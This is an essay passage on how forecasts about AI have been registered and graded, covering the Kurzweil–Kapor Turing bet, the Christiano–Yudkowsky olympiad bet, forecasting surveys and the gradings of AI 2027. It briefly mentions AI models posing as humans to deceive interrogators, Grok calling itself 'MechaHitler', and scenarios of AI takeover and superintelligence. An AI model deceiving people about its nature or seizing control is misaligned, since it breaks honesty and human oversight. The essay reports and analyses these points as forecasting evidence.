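Some of these problems would have been easy to fix. The institute's database included 162 predictions that gave no date for human-level AI. Armstrong could have drawn ten of them at random, as he did with ten of Kurzweil's paragraphs in 2012. Two people could then have extracted the testable claims separately and compared their versions before looking up what happened.

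## Forecasts registered in advance: bets, platforms and surveys

Anyone who grades an old prediction has to decide which statements to count, what they meant and how sure the author was, usually while already knowing the outcome. A forecaster can settle these points in advance by registering a question, a rule for answering it, a deadline and a probability. Nobody can then leave out the failures, and a wrong forecast made at 95% scores worse than one made at 55%. When several people answer the same question, each forecast also serves as a baseline for the others, which the gradings of Kurzweil and the novelists lacked.

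Even a registered question about 2060 can't be settled before 2060, so most registered questions cover only the next few years. It is unclear how much the answers reveal about someone's views on the distant future. The rule for settling a question can also turn out to be ambiguous, because whoever writes it has to guess years in advance what might happen.

### From idea futures to Metaculus

Hanson, later a main contributor to Overcoming Bias, was an AI researcher when he thought of "idea futures" in the autumn of 1988. *Idea Futures* explains that he believed the media reward pundits for telling good stories and supporting one another rather than for being right. He wanted betting markets on disputed questions in science and technology instead. Traders in such a market can buy shares that pay $1 if a claim comes true. A trader who thinks the claim has an even chance expects to gain 20 cents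 on average from a share bought at 30 cents. Purchases like this push the price up until it roughly matches what the traders believe, so others can read it as a probability. A sponsor can also subsidise a market on an obscure question to make research into it worthwhile, which Hanson called an "information prize". *Idea futures* (Hanson, 1992) described the goal as a visible expert consensus with clear incentives for honesty.

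Gambling laws kept Hanson from using real money. He helped set up an internal market at the software company Xanadu in 1990, according to Foresight Institute's *Robin D Hanson*, and designed a board game that he failed to market. A discussion group in Calgary read his 1992 article and built a play-money version for the web. Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures* dates the public test version to 23 September 1994. Players could soon add their own claims, and by April 1995 there were over 600. From November 1994 the site automatically posted its odds to internet newsgroups, which left a dated record of what the players believed.

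The game became the Foresight Exchange in the autumn of 1996, as the Times of India (1998) reported, and grew to over 1,500 players and 200 questions. Hanson thought its odds were often too optimistic and that a real-money market would do much better, but Gwern writes in *Prediction Markets* that play-money markets are about as accurate as real-money ones.

Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation started in 2002, records a statement, a deadline, the arguments of two named people and a stake that goes to the winner's chosen charity. Bettors put their reputations at risk, but an even-money bet doesn't show how confident either side is. A bet also requires an opponent. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe offering Elon Musk a bet on human-level AI. Other experts raised the pool to $500,000, and Kevin Kelly, who had named the Maes–Garreau law and co-founded the Long Now Foundation, offered to host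 the bet, but Musk didn't reply.

By 2009, Less Wrong members were also using PredictionBook, a site where people attach a probability and a date to any statement. It involves no money and needs no opponent. The site shows users how often predictions they made at a given probability, such as 70%, came true. Gwern believes that practising on thousands of predictions there improved his calibration. But because users write their own predictions, a good record may consist mostly of easy ones.

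Metaculus, which opened in 2015, gives thousands of people the same questions with written rules for settling them. They enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution for a date or quantity. The site publishes a median weighted towards recent forecasts and a second aggregate weighted towards people with good records. Metaculus averages each person's score over the time the question was open, so a forecast that stood for two months counts twice as much as one that stood for a month. Nobody can earn a good score just by updating on the last day.

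### Kurzweil against Kapor

In *Bet 1*, the first wager on Long Bets, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

Turing never specified how long the conversation should last or how expert the judges should be, so the two men needed rules of their own. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set them out:

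- Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person with a middle position form a committee. They choose three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
- Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to seem human, and they may invent their life stories.
- Each judge labels every candidate human or machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
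- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to match or beat that of at least two foils.

The computer has to meet both conditions before the end of 2029. Each session includes at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass, which could decide the bet. Even if the judges couldn't tell the computer from a person, it could fail the ranking condition by chance up to half the time. At a 50% failure rate, it would meet that condition in at least one of three trials 88% of the time, but in all three only 13% of the time.

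The bet is still open, but language models have already passed an easier test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. After five minutes, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time when the model had instructions to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time when it didn't. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

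The bet's interviews are 24 times as long as those chats, and the committee can pick judges who know how to expose a machine. The psychologist Gary Marcus similarly argued in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling many people briefly doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finland, but adds that a model may pass in one social setting and fail in another. Kurzweil himself found the chatbot Eugene Goostman lacking when people announced in 2014 that it had passed, and he said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). However, GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025 and is far behind the models of late 2026, so its limits are weak evidence of what a machine could do in 2029.

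Forecasters favour Kurzweil, though it isn't clear by how much. In September 2025, the 524 people who had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance. A month later, the median forecast on another Metaculus question (2022) was that an AI would pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test in May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of that year. The two forecasts can both be reasonable if the bet's test is easier. Otherwise, the two groups disagree.

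Kurzweil and Kapor chose a Turing test for their bet as a sign of human-level intelligence, but a machine could be better than people at most intellectual work and still lose the bet for Kurzweil because it was bad at hiding its ability. The San Diego researchers found that models passed by making mistakes as a person would. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a prediction market about a demanding Turing test, thought Kurzweil should lose on a literal reading because nobody would train an AI to lie as well as the test requires. That seems too strong, since a prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 pose as a person for five minutes.

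### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. In November 2021 they struggled to find a question that would test this soon. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made several events more likely than his own did, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win such a bet only once the end of the world looked close, which would leave little time to pay him.

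Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six hard problems. In early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano invited him to change that figure, then treated it as exactly 16%. They bet what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money.

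AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Before that, people had argued about whether the bet's deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year, because both men had worded it in more than one way. On the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked to settle the bet according to whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

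The size of the resulting shift in belief follows from Bayes' rule. To update the odds between two forecasters, one multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

$$\text{gold: } \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{no gold: } \frac{0.84}{0.92} \approx 0.91$$

Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, Yudkowsky's share would have fallen only to 48%. Christiano described the stakes as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and an eighth of a bit for himself if none did. The stakes were unequal because both men expected no gold.

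The stated probability matters as much as the side a person takes. If Yudkowsky had said 30%, as one commenter did, a win would have counted in his favor by a factor of 3.75, but a loss would also have counted more against him. This is why Christiano asked him to name any higher figure in advance. At a factor of two per win, it would take seven independent wins to move from even odds to more than 100 to 1.

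Even a two-to-one update may be too large. Another commenter would have multiplied the odds by only about 1.05, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that a small update was reasonable, since the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, while readers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He also thought the bet was weak evidence about whether trends in AI are smooth, because theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

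A gold medal is a noisy measure as well. The score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, so an AI benefits if the problems are hard for people but suit a machine, as Epoch AI noted before the 2025 contest. Christiano had tried to avoid this problem by making a second forecast, which gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests. The gold-winning systems of 2025 each solved five problems and failed on the sixth, so that forecast held up. He had said in advance that he would change his views somewhat less after such a result.

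Both men were also less accurate than some bystanders. In early 2022 one commenter found the market on the question at 58% and bet it down to 40%, which seemed "a steal" at the time. Either price was a better forecast than 8% or 16%. The commenter also complained that the bet would lock up play money for years, which is a general weakness of long-range markets. If a share certain to pay $1 in ten years costs 90 cents, buying it earns about 1% a year, so traders have little reason to correct the price.

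Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Few people who bet on AI do this, and without it a bet can be settled and then ignored. After this bet was over, a reader admitted to having lost track of the underlying disagreement. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* reports that the other bettor asked how winning such bets could lead people to change their minds.

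### Forecasts of what AI systems can do

A bet compares two people's forecasts on one question. Three larger exercises show how forecasters in general have done, and these forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve.

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom it reached through social media and its newsletter. About half the questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems. The respondents were far from typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI analysed the results:

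| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
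| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents expected companies to train their models specifically for that benchmark, and others thought that scores rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Both arguments were sensible, but the best score stayed near 80%, and Epoch AI's analyst couldn't fully explain why. Different models had together solved 87% of the problems, so at least some of those the top-scoring model failed were solvable.

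The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect only because it mixed forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The announcement came while the survey was open and raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%. The earlier forecasts were much too low, and the later ones were somewhat too high.

The measurements also changed during the year, so fixing in advance which scores would count did not guarantee that those scores would keep the same meaning. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July. The 24% for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own testing, but the final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was under 19%.

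Forecasters looking further ahead made larger errors. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

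| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the IMO by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' figure for the IMO is almost the same as Christiano's. Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more each time. Multiplying the ratios, as in the bet, gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be very strong evidence for the experts' view if the results were independent, but all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved.

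Metaculus forecasters made the same kind of error in an earlier tournament, for which Open Philanthropy commissioned questions in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at where each outcome fell in the predicted distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of their distributions. This was roughly true overall for the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023, but only because errors on different types of question cancelled out. Benchmark scores tended to come out higher than expected, while the amount of computing power and the number of research papers tended to come out lower.

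This makes "unbiased on average" a poor description of a forecaster, because the average depends on how many questions of each type someone wrote. Some of the questions also had little to do with AI progress. Prieto noted that those about the world's top supercomputers mostly tracked machines that run scientific simulations, some of them without the graphics chips that AI uses.

### Money, risk and public attention

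Outside the benchmarks, the errors go in both directions. Respondents to the AI Digest survey greatly underestimated revenue, which grew to almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the baseline of $4.7 billion, which was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to it, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which closes roughly 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because respondents did not foresee that revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year, even though they expected AI to transform the world very soon.

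Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Epoch AI's analyst suspected that many people had picked a small round number. Some who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and safety fears to attract much more attention.

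The survey also included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Respondents gave median probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The medians' Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents by. Models could reach the higher weapons level either by inventing truly new threats or by giving useful help to people with only basic training. Many respondents doubted the first and didn't expect the second, and they were wrong about the second. The fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

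The tournament participants who underestimated AI were much too optimistic about green technology, so their general optimism or pessimism about technology can't explain the error. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Capturing carbon requires people to build and pay for large plants, whereas a new model can raise a benchmark score on the day it is released. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 had a similar weakness, since readers found them more accurate about hardware than about what people would do with it. AI revenue is the main exception, because it depends on customers and still exceeded the forecasts.

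### How much skill the forecasts show

Forecasts can also be judged by whether they beat a simple alternative, such as answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). In 2023 critics said that Metaculus was close to chance on AI, citing a score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of its questions. Over all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, its community scored 0.207, and its aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182.

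Metaculus also argued that 0.207 is better than it looks. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% is right seven times in ten, which gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the questions are so hard that 70% is the best forecast available, nobody can do better without more information. The defence is fair, but a score near 0.21 could come from either good forecasts on hard questions or mediocre forecasts on easier ones. One reader asked for the data because Metaculus had a conflict of interest in grading itself, and Metaculus pointed to its public interface.

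The community did better on questions about dates and quantities. Its error on 88 of these was 0.096, on a scale comparable to the Brier score, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Prieto was less impressed by the tournament forecasts. About 70% beat an even spread, but their average score was much worse than for the site's other questions about quantities, despite prize money. He found no sign that forecasts made two years ahead were worse than those made within a year, which is mildly encouraging, though two years is a short range.

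An even spread is an easy baseline to beat. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters on average failed to beat two other simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The trend rule's performance gives some support to Kurzweil's practice of extending curves to forecast a few years ahead, at least for quantities that have a trend to extend.

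The AI Digest respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the seven questions in the table above, the share of ranges that contained the answer went from 58% (for revenue) to 87%, with an average of 77%. That looks like good calibration, but hundreds of people were forecasting the same seven numbers, so one surprise could make most of them wrong together.

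None of this has yet shown whose long-range views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. In the tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about the risk of human extinction were all close to zero. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, so a modest relationship could still emerge.

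The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Making Bostrom the judge avoids having to define the term eight years in advance, but it makes the answer depend on his definition.

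## Checks of the community's own forecasts

Kurzweil and the science fiction writers were outsiders, so their low scores did little harm to the rationalist community. Since 2022 its members have also been grading one another's forecasts about AI. These forecasters have followers who act on their predictions, and they usually respond to the people who grade them.

### How far to trust Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky began to write publicly that AI was all but certain to kill everyone. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel noticed that this frightened people even where Yudkowsky offered no new arguments, and concluded that many of them were deferring to him. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), he argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. He gave six reasons:

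- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to hit on a key insight and write an AI that would improve itself and soon take over the world.
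- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to argue that AI is dangerous, although later critics thought the theorem implied little about real systems.
- He had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this record into account.

Only the forecasts about nanotechnology and the small team had dates that had passed. The 2008 forecast has partly failed, because progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data, though it is still unknown whether AI will one day improve itself abruptly. Hanson's side of the debate fits the record better on computing power, but he had praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end. The cases from the 2010s are judgments about arguments, so they won't persuade a reader who finds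 those arguments convincing.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. The examples show that Yudkowsky made serious errors, but because the sample is biased, they don't show how often. Anissimov's list of Kurzweil's seven failures has the same limitation. Garfinkel also thought his examples showed a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. To establish that, he would have needed to count the dramatic predictions that came true, or check whether he could draw up an equally long list for other prominent thinkers.

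Garfinkel later explained how he had found the examples in a comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come to think that a dramatic belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He used the first examples that came to mind, then realised he couldn't show that they were typical. He said that in a second version he would either defend his conclusion about deference properly or drop it, and might leave out the theorem. He stood by including the nanotechnology forecast, which someone had likened to a bad high school essay. He replied that few 20-year-olds start an organisation to avert a catastrophe they expect within a decade, and that the forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one about AI.

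Garfinkel's main critic in the comments thought that a mixed record was "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. The critic argued that people should look to Yudkowsky for ideas to take seriously, not for exact probabilities. But the critic agreed that Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident, so they differed only over what to do about it. Garfinkel would give Yudkowsky less weight, while the critic would shrink his probabilities first and then give them a good deal of weight.

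The critic gave the example of an organisation whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and everyone else gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight yields 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% ≈ 20%. The critic considered this difference, about a factor of two from everyone else's estimate, negligible next to the other uncertainties in funding AI safety work. Another commenter replied that some decisions are far more sensitive to such differences. For example, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI catastrophe is 99.99% likely, but in half of them if it is 50% likely.

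Shrinking the probabilities first seems sensible, but deciding by how much requires a representative record of forecasts, which Garfinkel didn't have time to compile. Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano on the mathematical olympiad is one of the few registered forecasts that could go into that record, and it slightly favours Yudkowsky.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that describes AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it one year at a time, each time imagining the most plausible next year he could. He didn't expect every detail to come true.

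Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he had helped Kokotajlo write the new scenario he was introducing. Spicer, who had tested language models on Arb's gradings, checked the earlier story more systematically in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He graded 35 predictions from its first three years on Arb's scale.

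| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 83% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 58% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 73% |

The hit rate excludes the middle column. Spicer's own bottom row has 8 and 6 instead of 9 and 7, an addition error that a reader noticed.

Kokotajlo's hit rate of 73% is far above the 48% that volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, but Kurzweil was looking ten years ahead and Kokotajlo only one to three. Kokotajlo's accuracy also fell in the later years of his story. Spicer compared him with Asimov, whose predictions averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness against Kokotajlo's 1.43, but noted that this was unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and included items as vague as "the hype is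 building".

The journalist Clara Collier went through the whole story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). His best predictions were about how people would use language models. He foresaw that developers would have models write "notes to self" before answering, which people now call chain of thought, and would then combine models into "bureaucracies" in which one model calls on another or reviews its work. He predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026, and he and Collier both thought that was right. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by then, and said in the interview that the number was already in the billions.

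Other predictions turned out worse:

- The chip shortage was supposed to ease in 2024 as new factories opened. Spicer found seven new factories from 2022 to 2024, none of which could make the most advanced chips.
- AI propaganda and censorship were supposed to push liberals and conservatives onto separate internets. Kokotajlo conceded that he was probably wrong, though he thought the propaganda might be having effects that nobody can see.
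- Developers were supposed to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. They used problems in coding, mathematics and web research instead.
- Assistants were supposed to play video games with their users. Kokotajlo said he should have worked out what this would cost and how little it would earn.

Nearly all of Kurzweil's timing errors came from expecting things too soon. Kokotajlo also expected some things too late. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that an AI would rival people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Spicer thought Kokotajlo's story was, if anything, too cautious about what AI would be able to do, and better on technical matters than on society.

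Graders disagreed even about this recent, well-documented period. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. Spicer listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

Collier found the record alarming because it made the frightening parts of Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027, harder to dismiss. Asked how much weight to give it, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The 2021 story covers the steps from predicting text to generating it, then to chain of thought and agents. AI 2027 adds several larger steps, including an intelligence explosion. His caution is also justified because the 2021 story's success led people to revisit it, and neither Spicer nor Collier compared the story with what other close observers of AI expected that year.

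### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and two others published AI 2027 in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the part of the story set in 2025, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded.

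A simple count of hits and misses would have told them little, because a scenario can be wrong about every date and still describe the right course of events at the wrong speed. They therefore gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. One natural way to calculate it is

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{months the scenario takes to reach the actual level}}{\text{months that have really passed}}$$

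In the scenario, for instance, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is 2/6 or 33% of the scenario's pace. Lifland later graded company value at 44%, so that grade must come from a slightly different calculation.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

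The authors put the overall pace at about 65%. They averaged the predictions by category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These direct figures are higher mainly because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The authors didn't want computing power to dominate because they were less uncertain about how much of it companies would have than about what AI could do with it. That is a good reason, and the figure they chose made their scenario look worse. But they chose the method after the results were in, and the choice matters because the results range from 58% to 84%.

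The result for one prediction depends on which version of the scenario's forecast is checked. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. This time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the authors' forecasting model of April 2025, so the model's forecast was almost exactly right. But the graph they had shared with the public contained an error and showed a steeper curve. Actual growth was only 0.66 times the pace on that graph, which made the graph's forecast about 50% too fast. The authors published both figures, but the graph is the better version to treat as the prediction because it is the one people could have relied on.

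The worst grade was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts (2026), a blog about AI, argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and stood at only 17% of the prediction, while benchmarks and data centres made up much of the 65%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was a pace rather than a level, and that most of the shortfall came from a revised estimate of the starting point. After AI 2027 appeared, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025.

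A made-up example shows how this affects the grade. Suppose the authors thought in April 2025 that AI made research 20% faster, and predicted 40% by December. They later decide that the true figures were 3% in April and 23% in December. The gain is 20 points, as they predicted, but measured from their original starting point it is only 3 points, or 15% of the prediction. Kokotajlo wrote to readers of the AI Futures Project's blog that this method "arguably" graded the scenario too harshly. The grade seems fair as a measure of accuracy, because the authors were wrong about how useful AI already was, but it is misleading as an estimate of how fast the speedup is growing.

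The authors also checked the story sentence by sentence and found most of its descriptions on pace. They marked one clear miss. The story gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real gap between the top American companies was at most about two months. They admitted that their account of how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. The story also predicted that chatbots would no longer behave as badly without prompting as some had in 2023 and 2024. The authors hesitated over this prediction because xAI's Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, partly at users' urging.

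Readers thought some of these grades were too generous. One pointed out that no real model could yet handle tasks that take a person between a week and a month, as OpenBrain's model Agent-1 was supposed to, and asked how the descriptions of Agent-1 could be mostly correct. Another objected to the grade of "on track" for help with bioweapons. That grade was based on OpenAI and Anthropic raising their official risk levels, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger.

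### Turning a pace into dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo wanted more than a grade. They used the 65% to stretch the rest of the scenario. From April 2025 to the start of 2027, when the takeoff begins, is 21 months, and 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months leads to December 2027. The end of the takeoff moves from 33 months after publication to 51, or mid-2029. The other averages give noticeably different dates:

| Pace | How the authors got it | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
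|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The arithmetic assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. After nine months at 65% of the predicted pace, reality is about three months behind. If it stays three months behind, the takeoff begins in April 2027, eight months earlier than if the whole scenario takes proportionally longer. Kurzweil's defenders faced the same choice between a fixed delay ("ten years late") and a proportional one ("twice as long"). The uplift grade supports something closer to a fixed delay, since the authors think they had the slope roughly right and the starting level wrong.

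There are also reasons to expect the gap to widen. In AI 2027, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so if it helps less than forecast in one year, progress should be slower the next. Separately from the grading, the authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. When they put this into another forecasting model, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, which delayed its start by about six months and its end by about a year.

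A more basic difficulty is that nine months of ordinary progress can't test the extraordinary part of AI 2027. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which things carry on as usual until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Even if the first proves accurate, the second may not. The blog's author had written that believers and sceptics expect much the same events until AI can do nearly everything people can. Lifland disagreed. He expected a good deal of evidence before then, but worried that it would be too ambiguous to change minds.

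The authors described their method in four steps: write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it or going in a different direction, and adjust its speed. They gave a number for speed but no rule for deciding when events have departed from the scenario. Without such a rule, almost any result short of a complete halt can count as the same scenario running late.

### Gradings later in 2026

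By August the estimated pace had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an AI that could replace a company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

The figure rose partly because revenue had overtaken the scenario, and Lifland had reported in the spring that company values were about on trend too. It also rose partly because the August list left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst misses, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping old items is reasonable when estimating current speed, since a score that lagged the scenario in 2025 is weak evidence of where AI stands now. But any account of the scenario's accuracy should include them, so the August figure can't replace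 the February one as a grade.

The forecasters' biggest error by then was about public attention to AI, which had not changed in the survey they used to measure it. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader answered that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and that the survey deserved more trust than the forecasters' impression. One of the forecasters agreed that this was right for anyone with no other evidence, but suggested leaving public attention out of the calculation because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is true, but leaving it out would also have raised the average, so they should have made that choice before they knew the result.

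They thought that the scenario's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate and that the next one, "China Wakes Up", had not. They saw no sign that China's government was bringing its AI projects together or putting great effort into acquiring computing power, as it does in the scenario. They thought the scenario was about right in placing China's best models six months behind, but that American companies had not reached the level of security it describes.

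Kokotajlo found it striking that three ways of extrapolating to automated coding gave nearly the same date, and that the pace of AI 2027 gave a similar one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three extrapolations and the authors acknowledged in a note that they might have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. After more than a year of checking, he moved his forecast only one month earlier to account for the grading.

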